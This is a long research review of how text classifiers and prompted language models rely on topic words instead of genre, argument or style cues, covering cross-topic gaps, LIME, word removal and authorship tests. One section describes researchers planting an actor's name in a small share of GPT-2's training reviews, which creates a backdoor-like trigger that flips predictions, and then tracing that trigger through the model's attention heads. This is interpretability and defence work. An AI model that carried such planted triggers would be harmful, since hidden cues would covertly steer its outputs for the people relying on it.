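The bigger problem is that each genre has its own source. A classifier can identify a "review" by recognising how Amazon's customers write, and a piece of "information" by recognising Wikipedia's house style. Roussinov and Sharoff removed numbers and punctuation and took each passage from a random position in the document, which eliminates only some of these clues. RoBERTa's best average, 94.9, is above the 93 percent that human raters reached on a sample of the texts, which may mean it had learned something about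 the sources that people don't use when they judge genre.

The direction in which this biases the gap is unclear. House style is the same on every topic, so a classifier that relies on it should score higher off-topic, making the gap look smaller. But the sources also cover different parts of a topic. If Wikipedia's sports texts are about players and Amazon's are about equipment, a classifier trained on-topic can separate them without learning genre, which would make the gap look larger.

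### Adding synthetic texts on the missing topic

As a remedy, Roussinov and Sharoff generated artificial training texts on the topic that the off-topic set lacked. They first reduced each training document to its ten most topical words, using the score

score(w, D) = n × Σ L(D, t) × L(w, t),

where n is how often the word w occurs in the document D, the sum runs over all topics t, and L is the topic model's score for a document or a word. Suppose a document scores 0.8 on sports and 0.2 on finance, and "match" scores 0.05 on sports and 0 on finance. If the word occurs three times, its score is 3 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.12.

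For each genre, they then fine-tuned a small version of T5, a model that turns one text into another, to rebuild the documents from these keywords. Next, they took keywords from documents about the test topic and had each of the six generators write a text from them. The same football keywords would produce a fake news report, a fake review, a fake blog post and so on. They added as many synthetic texts as there were real ones.

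Average F1 rose by about 3 to 6 points, depending on the model and the amount of data. RoBERTa, for instance, went from 52.1 to 58.1 with 30 texts per genre and from 78.8 to 81.7 with 1,000. That closes about a fifth of the gap. The paper's example of a single-topic gain is a rise from 57.6 to 73.0, but its detailed results for RoBERTa include a larger one, from 49.0 to 75.5 on sports. With 1,000 texts per genre, the synthetic texts lowered RoBERTa's score on eight of the 25 topics, mostly ones where the gap was already small. The score on business, for example, fell from 93.8 to 88.5.

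In control experiments, synthetic texts had almost no effect when they were generated without topic control or from off-topic keywords. Shuffling the synthetic texts' genre labels also removed the benefit. So the method seems to work because the classifier is trained on texts that contain the new topic's words and have the correct genre labels. The published samples are barely coherent, which suggests that the synthetic texts help mainly by spreading each topic word over all six genres, so that the word no longer predicts any of them.

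This remedy needs unlabelled texts on the new topic, because the keywords come from them. It suits a developer who already has many unlabelled documents about medicine, for example, but it can't prepare a classifier for a topic that nobody has anticipated.

### When the training examples are in the prompt

A large language model can classify texts without changes to its weights. In few-shot prompting, also called in-context learning, the user puts a few labelled examples in the prompt and asks the model to label a new text. In zero-shot prompting, the user describes the task but gives no examples. A few examples can't retrain a model, so one might expect few-shot prompting to avoid the topic-word shortcut.

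In a pilot reported in *BERT Goes Off-Topic*, Roussinov and Sharoff gave ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, five examples each of two genres and asked it to classify another text. Over 72 trials, it was right 83 percent of the time with on-topic examples and 42 percent with off-topic ones. People were right 88 percent of the time. Guessing would have given 50 percent, so at 42 percent the model had failed at the task entirely, and topic words alone don't explain that. The researchers noticed that with off-topic examples it more often confused the two classes when it combined its reasons.

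Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina (2024), in *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection*, repeated the test more systematically with six models. For each of the 25 topics, they picked two genres at random and had the model classify ten on-topic texts using a five-shot prompt. In a second task, four of the models had to distinguish human writing from text generated by Claude 3 Sonnet.

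The experiments used three kinds of prompt. The basic genre prompt asked the model to work out criteria from the examples and apply them, without saying that the classes were genres. The prompt with simple control told it to classify by genre or, in the second task, not to use the topic. The prompt with detailed control listed features to consider, such as tone, purpose and sentence structure, and banned criteria that mention any specific topic. The table gives accuracy in percent.

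| Task and model | On-topic examples, basic prompt | Off-topic examples, basic prompt | Off-topic, simple control | Off-topic, detailed control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genre: GPT-4o | 90.4 | 68.8 | 70.0 | 76.0 |
| Genre: Claude 3 Opus | 85.6 | 72.0 | 77.2 | 78.4 |
| Genre: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.4 | 75.6 | 81.6 | 82.0 |
| Genre: Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79.6 | 70.8 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Genre: Claude 3 Sonnet | 75.6 | 64.4 | 65.6 | 66.0 |
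| Genre: GPT-3.5 | 71.2 | 60.8 | 62.8 | 63.2 |
| Generated text: Claude 3.5 Haiku | 87.6 | 73.2 | 76.4 | 82.0 |
| Generated text: GPT-4o | 82.8 | 65.2 | 68.4 | 85.2 |
| Generated text: Claude 3 Sonnet | 77.2 | 68.4 | 69.2 | 76.4 |
| Generated text: GPT-3.5 | 64.8 | 64.8 | 67.2 | 66.0 |

With the basic prompt, every model did worse on genre when the examples were off-topic. GPT-4o ranked first with on-topic examples but fourth with off-topic ones, and its drop of 21.6 points was the largest. DeBERTa showed much the same pattern on the UKP corpus. Each percentage is based on 250 texts and has a standard error of roughly 2 to 3 points, so the large gaps are unlikely to be noise, but many of the small differences between prompts could be. For example, GPT-4o's gain from simple control is three texts.

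Using the topic is not really a mistake under the basic prompt. If the Class 1 examples are all reviews of novels and the Class 2 examples are all news about elections, "Class 1 is about books" is a reasonable reading of the task. Fine-tuned classifiers face the same ambiguity, which can only be resolved by changing the training data or method. With a prompted model, the user can explain what the classes are. That helped the two strongest Claude models by 5 to 6 points but did little for the others on genre.

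Detailed control helped every model, and Roussinov and colleagues conclude that it closed about a third of GPT-4o's gap on genre and all of its gap on generated text. This comparison is flawed because they report no scores for detailed control with *on-topic* examples. If a list of useful stylistic features also raises accuracy on familiar topics, as it might, the gap would have shrunk less than it seems. GPT-4o's results on generated text suggest this, since it scored higher with off-topic examples and detailed control (85.2) than with on-topic examples and the basic prompt (82.8).

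Removing parts of the detailed prompt gave weak support for this reading. GPT-4o's accuracy on genre fell from 76.0 to 72.8 percent without the list of genre features and to 74.4 percent without the explanation of what counts as topical. The list of features to look for may have helped the model more than the explanation of what to ignore.

The gaps on generated text need a different explanation from the gaps on genre. Claude wrote each artificial text on the same topic as a human original, so topic words should have been nearly useless as a clue, apart from accidents in a few examples. A gap can still appear without a topic-word shortcut, because off-topic examples may be less informative than on-topic ones about how a machine writes on a subject such as sports.

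All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published the same comparison for the much stronger models of 2026.

### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

In a 2023 study, Waldis and colleagues compared how well few-shot prompting and fine-tuning handle new topics in argument data. They gave GPT-3.5, Llama-2-Chat (70 billion parameters) and Orca-2, a smaller model trained for reasoning, four examples for each test item. Over seven English tasks, GPT-3.5 averaged 64.9, Llama-2-Chat 60.4 and Orca-2 66.2. DeBERTa-v3, a far smaller model, averaged 71.2 after prompt-based fine-tuning.

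The average combines two kinds of test. Fine-tuning did better on the four tasks where the topics changed. Prompting did better on two tasks where models were trained on some datasets and tested on another. One was stance detection across social media, news and debates, and the other was deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In both, the mix of labels differed sharply between training and test data. Even with the better of two training methods, fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3 fell from 63.3 to 33.0 on stance and from 95.4 to 60.2 on the sentence pairs. A fine-tuned model can learn the label frequencies of its training data, whereas a model prompted with four examples gets little information about them.

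Waldis and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning suits new topics and prompting suits new domains with different label frequencies. That is plausible, but they also warn that the large models may have seen popular test sets word for word in pre-training. They name RTE and SemEval-2016, which belong to the two tasks on which prompting outperformed fine-tuning.

The conclusion may also be out of date. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies language models that grade other models' answers. It finds that prompting a large model without examples works better than fine-tuning on data from another domain. But grading answers is a different task from classifying arguments, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

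### Generative classifiers

Some researchers hoped that language models such as GPT would avoid shortcuts because they are generative, meaning that they estimate how probable a text is. BERT-style classifiers are discriminative, meaning that they estimate P(y | x), the probability of a label y given a text x. A generative classifier estimates P(x | y), the probability of the text given the label, and picks the label with the highest P(x | y) × P(y).

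By Bayes' rule, generative and discriminative classifiers would always agree if their estimates were perfect. In the earlier example with topics A and B, both would then rely on the topic. Any protection against this shortcut must therefore come from how the models learn from limited data.

In *Generative vs Discriminative?*, Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) found that generative classifiers were more prone to shortcuts than discriminative ones. They first trained small generative and discriminative networks of nearly equal size on artificial data in which a spurious feature matched the label 90 percent of the time. The generative network relied on that feature more. They then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite sentences from film reviews in Gen Z slang or Shakespearean English. In the most skewed training set, style matched sentiment 90 percent of the time, with slang for positive sentences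 and Shakespearean English for negative ones. In the test set, the style was random.

Kasa and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any combination of style and label. It was about 27 percent for BERT and close to zero for a generative classifier based on GPT-2. They reported overall accuracy of about 90 percent for both, but that figure can't come from a test with evenly mixed styles and labels. Each combination would make up a quarter of such a test, so a classifier that got nearly all of one combination wrong couldn't score much above 75 percent overall.

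Kasa and colleagues' second dataset is closer to the topic-word problem. It contains online comments labelled as toxic or not, and mentions of groups such as Muslims or gay people correlate with the label. Worst-group accuracy was 44.8 percent for pre-trained BERT and 32.8 percent for generative GPT-2. They argue that a generative classifier has to account for everything in a text, including features unrelated to the label, while a discriminative one can ignore those features.

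GPT-2 did better, at 40.6 percent, when it was given the comment first and then predicted the label as the next word. A prompted language model produces its answer the same way, so this variant is more relevant to ChatGPT and its successors. But the researchers trained GPT-2 on labelled comments and did not test few-shot prompting. They also used a single random seed for the language experiments, so differences of a few points may not replicate.

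### Zero-shot classification and what the model has already read

Zero-shot prompting uses no labelled examples, so there are no training topics to overfit. The generalization gap is undefined because test topics can't be divided into in-topic and cross-topic.

Accuracy still varies by topic, even for zero-shot models. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested how well models classify responses to misinformation on Reddit. Zero-shot accuracy differed between topics about as much as it did between models ranked next to each other. When a fine-tuned model does badly on a new topic, the topic itself may be harder.

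A zero-shot model may also have learned to associate topics with labels in pre-training. Pietroń and colleagues examined the errors that three of the best models in their study, including GPT-5.2, made on the UKP corpus. On the death penalty topic, the most common error, 43 percent of the total, was classifying a sentence without an argument as opposing capital punishment. One such sentence only described how the relevant laws had changed. On the marijuana topic, the most common error was classifying neutral sentences as supporting legalization.

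Pietroń and colleagues then looked more closely at one of the three models, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. On the death penalty, 37.7 percent of its errors were misclassified supporting arguments and 21.2 percent were misclassified opposing arguments, although the corpus has more than twice as many opposing arguments. A supporting argument was about four times as likely to be misclassified as an opposing one. They suspect that the models assign the stance they associate with a topic, which would be the topic-word shortcut without any labelled training data. Another possible explanation is that neutral sentences about executions contain more negative words. Rewriting the sentences to be about another topic could help separate the two explanations.

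Some of these apparent errors are not real. One annotator reviewed the 442 sentences about abortion on which GPT-5.2 disagreed with the corpus, and sided with the model on 87 of them. If the model were right in the same share of disagreements across the whole corpus, its accuracy would be about 82 percent instead of 78, before any correction for sentences that the model and the corpus both got wrong. A fine-tuned model has an advantage unrelated to topics, because it can learn how the annotators tend to label borderline cases.

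The same advantage probably matters for genre. In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages*, Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2025) compared zero-shot models, including GPT-5, with fine-tuned classifiers. The fine-tuned genre classifier beat most of the large models, and the researchers note that the task depends on a fixed set of labels with specific guidelines. Its lead was clearest on the South Slavic test sets, from which they had removed the difficult cases.

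They also kept their genre test sets off the public internet so that language models could not learn them in pre-training. The UKP corpus, however, has been available since 2018, and its sentences come from older web pages. A model may have been trained on the test sentences, possibly with their labels. Outsiders can't rule this out without access to the training data, so a high zero-shot score may partly reflect memorization.

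An "unseen topic" is a topic without labelled training examples, but a language model's pretraining data includes a great deal of text about nuclear energy and gun control, even when it excludes the test sentences. This was already true of BERT, which was pretrained partly on Wikipedia. One of the tasks that Waldis and colleagues used, finding relevant evidence, takes its sentences from Wikipedia, which may partly explain the small generalization gaps on that task. A stricter test for a large language model would need a controversy that began after its training data ended.

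Recent competitions also don't show whether prompting itself reduces reliance on topic words. In the 2026 Arabic stance competition, Albalawi and colleagues received entries that used fine-tuning, prompting, retrieval of similar examples and combinations of these, so the teams' scores on new topics reflect many design choices at once.

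## Which words the classifiers use: word weights and word removal

A generalization gap shows that a classifier learned something that fails on new topics, but it doesn't identify the words involved. Researchers can look for those words by estimating how much each word contributes to a prediction, or by removing a whole class of words and measuring how far the score drops. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues did both with BERT on the UKP corpus. Feger and colleagues later removed the opposite class of words from 17 datasets.

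### How LIME weighs words

Unlike a bag-of-words model, BERT has no coefficient that gives a word's influence. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, approximates the complicated classifier with a simple one that only has to be right about a single text and its close variants. For a sentence, it works like this:

1. Make hundreds or thousands of copies of the sentence, and delete a random selection of words from each.
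2. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability of the label of interest.
3. Give each copy a weight that is larger the more closely it resembles the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts these probabilities from which words are present. Its coefficients are the word weights.

The linear model g minimises Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where the sum runs over the copies z, f(z) is the classifier's probability for z, and π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) is the copy's weight. D is the copy's distance from the original sentence, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.

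Suppose a classifier gives a sentence with "guns" and "because" a probability of 0.80 of being an argument. Removing "guns" lowers the probability to 0.40, removing "because" lowers it to 0.75, and removing both lowers it to 0.35. If each word counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent, the linear model 0.35 + 0.40 × guns + 0.05 × because fits all four values exactly. LIME would then give "guns" eight times the weight of "because".

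Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to expose a shortcut much like the topic word. Their classifier sorted messages from two online discussion groups, one on atheism and one on Christianity, with 94.0 percent accuracy. But the words with large weights included "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were from the atheism group. A version trained without many of these words scored 88.6 percent on the original test set, but it scored 69.0 percent on a new collection of atheist and Christian websites, where the original classifier scored 57.3 percent.

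### How far to trust the weights

LIME's linear model can't represent combinations of words. Suppose a classifier gives a probability of 0.9 if a text contains both "not" and "bad", and 0.1 otherwise. Keeping or removing each word produces four variants of the text. If all four count equally, the best linear fit gives each word a weight of 0.4 and misses all four probabilities by 0.2.

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) inserted artificial tokens that determined the label into film reviews and online comments, so they knew which tokens a trained BERT was using. When a single token determined the label, LIME ranked it first in 98 to 100 percent of texts, using 3,000 altered copies of each text. When two tokens determined the label only in combination, LIME's top two places contained 59 to 88 percent of those tokens.

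LIME may understate how much a classifier uses "if", because "if" signals an argument mainly in combination with the words that follow it, while "guns" can work as a cue by itself. This could bias a comparison between topic words and argument markers.

The weights also depend on which copies LIME happens to draw. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (Burger, Chen and Le, 2023) compared explanations based on 1,000 to 7,000 copies with those based on the usual 5,000. For the same classifier and text, the explanations were on average only 72 to 84 percent similar, depending on the dataset. They varied most with few copies and long documents. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) notes that LIME remains popular despite this instability.

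Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues used only 500 copies per sentence. They argue that this does little harm because they add up the weights over hundreds of sentences. Adding up the weights helps with random errors, which tend to cancel out, but not with errors that always go in the same direction.

The way LIME deletes words may cause such errors. According to *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020), LIME picks the number of distinct words to delete at random, from one to all of them. It therefore deletes about half on average, and many of the resulting copies of the text are fragments unlike anything in the classifier's training data.

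### The heaviest words in the UKP corpus

For each of the eight UKP topics, Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the other seven, ran LIME on sentences from the held-out topic, and added up each word's weights towards the predicted label. Three annotators then sorted the 20 words with the highest totals for each topic into four groups. Argument words, such as "if", can introduce a claim or a reason in any debate. Topic words belong to the subject, and stance words express an opinion about it. The fourth group is mostly common words such as "the".

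The researchers report that 62.5 percent of the top 20 words were topic words. The lists they published don't support that figure:

| Held-out topic | Topic words | Argument words | Stance words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Cloning | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Death penalty | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Gun control | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| Marijuana legalization | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Minimum wage | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Nuclear energy | 8 | 3 | 2 |
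| School uniforms | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 53 | 19 | 32 |

That makes 53 topic words out of 160, or about a third. Leaving out the common words raises the share to about half. The main point still holds, because topic words outnumber argument words on every topic except cloning, and by almost three to one overall.

Adding up weights favours frequent words, which is why "the" and "is" rank so high. When the researchers divided by word frequency instead, rare stance words rose to the top and argument words almost disappeared. Topic words remained common on every topic except cloning.

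Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues also point out that their models did best on cloning, and they take this as a sign that relying less on topic words would improve cross-topic scores. This evidence is weak, because the model scored almost as well on the minimum wage (0.710, compared with 0.715 on cloning), where seven of the heaviest words were topic words.

Topic words rank surprisingly high, given that the model had no training sentences collected for the topic and so can't have learned directly that "reactors" goes with a label. One explanation is that pre-training gives related words similar representations, so the model can apply what it learned about the death penalty to "criminals" in a text on gun control. The researchers found little direct overlap, however: even among the 200 heaviest words, only "cost" was shared by as many as four topics. Word weights can't distinguish the first explanation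 from a second, that the model learned to check whether a sentence mentions the subject of a controversy at all, which is a legitimate part of the UKP task.

### Multi-task training

In multi-task training, a model learns several tasks at once and shares most of its weights between them. Earlier work suggested that this makes models less sensitive to spurious cues. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues therefore added up to three tasks to the UKP training: finding claims in Wikipedia sentences, finding claims in texts about vaccination, and rating how easy an argument is to interpret.

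To see whether the weights shifted, they calculated what share of a sentence's weight towards the argument labels fell on open-class words, then divided it by the share of the sentence's words that were open-class. A score of 1 would mean that the weight on open-class words was proportional to their number. The average was 1.42 for ordinary models and 1.40 for multi-task models, which was not a statistically significant difference. If half the words in a sentence are open-class, a score of 1.42 means that they get 71 percent of the weight.

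The researchers also tracked 47 argument markers, including "because", "therefore" and "proves". Both kinds of model gave these words more weight towards the argument labels than towards "no argument", so the markers had some influence. Multi-task training raised their weight for opposing arguments and lowered it for supporting ones, but the decrease disappeared when the researchers adjusted for word frequency.

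The scores barely changed either. Ordinary training averaged a macro F1 of 0.642 on held-out topics, and the best multi-task model averaged 0.644. A model also trained on the target topic reached 0.665. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues describe the improvement as a 35 percent reduction in error relative to that upper bound, but the reduction calculated from the published averages is about 9 percent. The scores also varied by 0.011 between random seeds.

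The upper bound implies a generalization gap of only about two points, more than half of which comes from the abortion topic. A developer who looked only at this gap would conclude that topic words hardly matter.

### Removing the content words

Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues then replaced every open-class word (nouns, verbs and adjectives) with a token meaning "unknown word" and trained BERT on the result, much as authorship researchers mask topical words to isolate style. In a second version, they kept 67 open-class words that occur in all eight topics, such as "money", "policy", "said" and "found".

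They also tested the second version on two datasets outside the UKP corpus. One contains Wikipedia sentences that IBM collected on 50 topics, and the other contains online texts about vaccination. Both datasets have only two labels, so scores on them are not comparable with scores on UKP.

| Training data | UKP, held-out topics | Wikipedia (IBM) | Vaccination |
|---|---|---|---|
| UKP, all words | 0.642 | 0.656 | 0.504 |
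| UKP, closed-class words and 67 shared words | 0.501 | 0.670 | 0.569 |
| UKP, closed-class words only | 0.481 | not tested | not tested |
| All four datasets, all words | 0.644 | 0.813 | 0.856 |

On the UKP corpus, removing the content words lowered the score substantially, but the restricted model with the shared words kept about two thirds of the full model's lead over always answering "no argument", which would score 0.24. On abortion, closed-class words alone scored 0.472, practically the same as all words (0.473).

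On the more distant datasets, the restricted model did better than the full one. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the full model overfits to spurious words. The 0.014 lead on Wikipedia is too small to be strong evidence, since they report no variation between seeds for this test. The 0.065 lead on vaccination is more convincing, but always answering "no argument" would score about 0.45 there, so the full model had learned very little that was useful for the task.

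The full model may also have failed on vaccination because it learned the task well. UKP arguments must address a given topic, and vaccination isn't one of the eight, so the model might reject sentences about vaccines as irrelevant. A model without access to topic words can't make that mistake. Under both explanations the problem is reliance on topic words, but under this one the model learned its training task correctly.

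### Removing the function words

Feger and colleagues ran the test in reverse. They started from 52 argument datasets and kept 17 that were reproducible, large enough, and suitable for labelling single sentences as argument or no argument. The texts include medical abstracts, earnings calls, presidential debates and tweets. They drew 850 sentences per label from each dataset and used 60 percent for training.

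They trained four models on each dataset and tested them on all 17. The best score on the dataset used for training averaged 0.79, and 97 percent of transfers to other datasets fell below that. The 97 percent figure exaggerates the difference, because eight of the 17 same-dataset scores are also below the average. Stronger evidence of poor transfer is that 62 percent of transfers scored under 0.65 and 8 percent under 0.5, the score expected from guessing with balanced labels. Some transfers did work, such as BERT's score of 0.82 on medical abstracts after training on other scientific literature.

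The researchers then deleted all function words, other very common words, discourse markers and punctuation, which together made up about half of each sentence. For example, "They should increase more routes to make people transport more easily" became "increase routes people transport easily". The table gives average macro F1 before and after the deletion. The columns for training on one dataset include the 17 tests where a model was tested on the same dataset it was trained on. The columns for joint training come from models trained on 16 datasets and tested on the remaining one.

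| Model | One dataset, all words | One dataset, after deletion | Joint training, all words | Joint training, after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRAP | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| BERT | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| RoBERTa | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| DistilBERT (a smaller BERT) | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

With one training dataset, the deletion lowered the scores of the three standard models by at most 0.02. The score of WRAP, which had extra pre-training on arguments, fell by 0.05, the only statistically significant drop. Feger and colleagues conclude that the standard models had not learned how arguments are built, while WRAP had learned something about it.

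These transfer scores are poor evidence for that conclusion because they were already close to chance. BERT averaged 0.58 and guessing gives 0.50, so even a model that relied entirely on function words could have lost only 0.08. WRAP started higher, so it could lose more.

The tests on the training datasets don't have this problem, because the scores had plenty of room to drop. In one dataset of online debates, the labels depend on five markers, such as "so", "if" and "but". The best score fell from 0.96 to 0.59 after the deletion, which confirms that the deletion removes such cues and that models use them when they are reliable. On the other 16 datasets, the best score averaged 0.79 before the deletion and 0.74 after it. On the UKP corpus, it fell only from 0.79 to 0.78. So content words were enough for nearly the full score on familiar data.

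Joint training raised every model's transfer score, and deleting function words then lowered BERT's and RoBERTa's scores by a statistically significant 0.03 each. This drop would fit with the two models having learned more from function words, which all 16 datasets share. But the joint models also had 16 times as much training data, so the variety of the data may not be the only reason their transfer scores rose. Most of what they learned still didn't depend on function words, since BERT kept 0.11 of its 0.14 lead over guessing after the deletion.

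### Putting the two removals together

On familiar data, classifiers given only content words score nearly as well as those given the full text. Classifiers given only function words and a few shared content words score worse on new UKP topics, but as well or better on distant datasets. We would expect these results if classifiers rely mostly on content words and those words transfer badly.

The two experiments removed words differently. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues replaced them with a token, which preserved the positions of the missing words, while Feger and colleagues deleted them. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) tested both methods on function words and found that deletion generally harmed language models' grammatical judgements more, because it also destroys information about position. Feger and colleagues therefore used the harsher method, which makes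 the small drops on familiar data more striking.

Neither experiment shows which words the original classifier used. A model retrained without some words can use other cues instead, as can a probe retrained on a representation without topic information. Removing half the vocabulary at once also can't show which of those words mattered.

*Stop Removing Stopwords* (2026) uses a more precise design for court opinions, deleting one word at a time and retraining the classifier. It also repeats part of the experiment with a different division of the data to measure how much scores vary by chance. With more than 18,000 candidate words per task, this is practical for a classifier that counts words and short phrases, but would take a great deal of computation for BERT.

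Verbs like "proves" pose another difficulty because they are content words but also real evidence of an argument. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues mask most of these verbs along with the topic words, while the deletion by Feger and colleagues generally leaves them in. Many arguments also have no marker. A reader who sees only "increase routes people transport easily" can still guess that someone is proposing more routes and giving a reason. Feger and colleagues assumed that such implicit arguments are rare and did not analyse them separately.

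### Do different definitions explain the failures?

Datasets define arguments differently. Some count any claim as an argument, others require evidence or reasoning, and one includes comparisons, such as a preference for one database program over another. A classifier that learned one definition perfectly would still make errors on a dataset that uses another. Feger and colleagues found that their models recognised 74 percent of non-arguments but only 56 percent of arguments, and they attribute part of this difference to conflicting definitions.

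Touché's *Generalizability of Argument Identification in Context 2026* (2026), a competition that builds on both studies, offers a way to check. It gave teams training data from ten of the 17 datasets and ranked their systems on 340 tweets from another. Annotators had labelled these tweets under the tweet dataset's own rules and under the rules of two training datasets, one of persuasive essays and one of presidential debates. A system could therefore be familiar with the essay and debate definitions but not with the tweets.

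| System | Essays | Tweets, essay rules | Debates | Tweets, debate rules | Tweets, own rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.2 with extracted context | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

RoBERTa lost about 9 points on the tweets even when the rules were familiar, and another 7 when they were not. Mistral-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, lost more in both steps. Different definitions therefore explain only part of the loss. The rest may come from topic words, the peculiar style of tweets, or both.

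The system built on GPT-5.2 did better on the tweets than on the essays and debates. It averaged 0.73 over the ten familiar datasets, behind RoBERTa (0.80) and Mistral (0.81), but scored 0.80 on the tweets, where RoBERTa scored 0.65 and Mistral 0.59. A developer choosing by the familiar datasets would have picked Mistral, which did worst of the three on the tweets. GPT-5.2 may have seen some of the tweets in pre-training because the dataset was already public, although the organisers anonymised the tweets and added new labels partly to reduce this risk.

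### Tracing a shortcut inside the model

Word weights and removal tests relate a classifier's input words to its output without examining its internal representations. Reliance on topic words is harder to identify in those representations because the model mixes information between words. *The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict a document's topic from a model's internal representations of its words. In the deeper layers of two BERT-style models, function words revealed the topic almost as well as content words did. A classifier that relies heavily on the representation of "if" in those layers could therefore still be relying on topic.

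Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, made the problem easier by planting the shortcut themselves. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on about 25,000 short film reviews and inserted one actor's name only into favourable reviews and another's only into unfavourable ones. With planted names in just 0.3 percent of the training reviews, accuracy depended heavily on the name:

| Test review | Original name | Name planted in favourable reviews | Name planted in unfavourable reviews |
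|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 84.1% | 96.8% | 54.3% |
| Unfavourable | 69.9% | 33.4% | 87.4% |

The misleading name lowered accuracy by 33 points on average. When 1 percent of the training reviews had a planted name, the model misclassified nearly every review with the misleading name. Even a name that occurred in 0.1 percent of reviews and matched the label only 80 percent of the time lowered accuracy by 4 points.

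Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching to find out how the name affected the prediction. They ran the model on a review with a planted name and on the same review with a neutral name. Then they reran the first version, but replaced the output of a single component with its output from the neutral run. If this greatly changed the difference between the model's scores for "positive" and "negative", the component had helped carry the effect of the name.

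The effect passed mainly through a few attention heads in the last two layers. An attention head copies information from earlier words to a later position, here the position where the model produces its label. An early layer adds information associated with the name, and the late heads then use it to push the prediction towards one label. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its representation of the name can't reflect later words in the review. The researchers therefore describe the shortcut as a premature decision.

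This route explains much but not all of the effect. The researchers transferred only these components' outputs from a review containing the name that had been planted in unfavourable reviews to one containing a neutral name. This reproduced 57 percent of the accuracy change on favourable reviews and 69 percent on unfavourable ones.

Switching off the heads reduced the average drop in accuracy caused by a misleading name from 30 points to 6, and barely changed accuracy on reviews with their original names. The remaining drop was less than 1 point on favourable reviews but 11 points on unfavourable ones.

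Eshuijs and colleagues used the finding to build an alternative to LIME. For each word, they multiply each important head's attention to the word by the amount of label information that head would copy from it, then add up the results. This separated planted names from neutral ones more clearly than LIME did, and it needs only one run of the model. But a high score shows where label information has collected, which isn't always the word it came from. A full stop, for instance, can score highly because it carries the meaning of the whole sentence.

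Topic words may be harder to trace than names. When Eshuijs and colleagues planted fewer names, more components were involved, and the most important head no longer distinguished planted names from random ones. A topic shortcut usually involves many words, each weakly linked to the label, and the researchers did not test whether a small set of heads would also process those words.

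## Experiments that separate topic from style

A classifier that scores lower on a new topic may have relied on the topic, or it may never have learned the property it was meant to recognise. Authorship research is well suited to separating these explanations because one person can write on several subjects, and researchers can choose which of those texts to use for training.

### The topic confusion task

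Altakrori, Cheung and Fung (2021), in *The Topic Confusion Task*, give different topics to different authors in training and swap the topics for testing. The classifier has to pick the author of each article from a fixed list. With four authors and two topics, the design looks like this:

| | Training articles | Test articles |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1: authors A and B | politics | world news |
| Group 2: authors C and D | world news | politics |

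Suppose A and B wrote about politics in the training articles, only C and D wrote about world news, and the test article is A's piece on world news. If the classifier attributes it to B, it has made a same-group error. The topic can't explain this confusion because A and B had the same training topic, so the classifier has probably failed to tell their styles apart. If it attributes the article to C or D, it has made a cross-group error and may have relied on the topic.

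The data are 508 *Guardian* articles by 13 writers, filed under politics, society, UK or world. The researchers retrieved the original articles because the commonly used version contained leftover web code and misfiled pieces. They then added articles, aiming for ten per writer on each topic, and ended up with 35 to 40 per writer. For each of 100 configurations, they shuffled the topics, picked 12 of the 13 writers and split them into two groups of six. Each training set therefore has only about 120 articles. They used the two remaining topics to choose settings.

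Most of the methods feed hand-designed features to a simple linear classifier. The features include word n-grams (sequences of up to three adjacent words), n-grams of part-of-speech tags such as "noun" and "verb", and 371 "stylometric" measures such as word length, punctuation and the frequency of function words. The first three columns of numbers are percentages of the test articles. The last column, calculated from the published averages, is the percentage of errors that were cross-group.

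| Features or model | Correct | Same-group error | Cross-group error | Cross-group share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stylometric | 63.1 | 15.7 | 21.2 | 57 |
| Part-of-speech n-grams | 72.0 | 11.5 | 16.6 | 59 |
| Character n-grams | 70.1 | 6.8 | 23.2 | 77 |
| Word n-grams | 62.5 | 7.9 | 29.6 | 79 |
| Character n-grams, masked text | 79.5 | 6.8 | 13.8 | 67 |
| Word n-grams, masked text | 76.8 | 7.9 | 15.3 | 66 |
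| Masked word n-grams, part-of-speech and stylometric | 83.3 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 60 |
| BERT, frozen | 33.1 | 19.9 | 47.0 | 70 |
| RoBERTa, frozen | 39.8 | 13.1 | 47.1 | 78 |
| BERT, one model per author | 51.6 | 8.2 | 40.2 | 83 |
| RoBERTa, one model per author | 57.8 | 7.1 | 35.1 | 83 |
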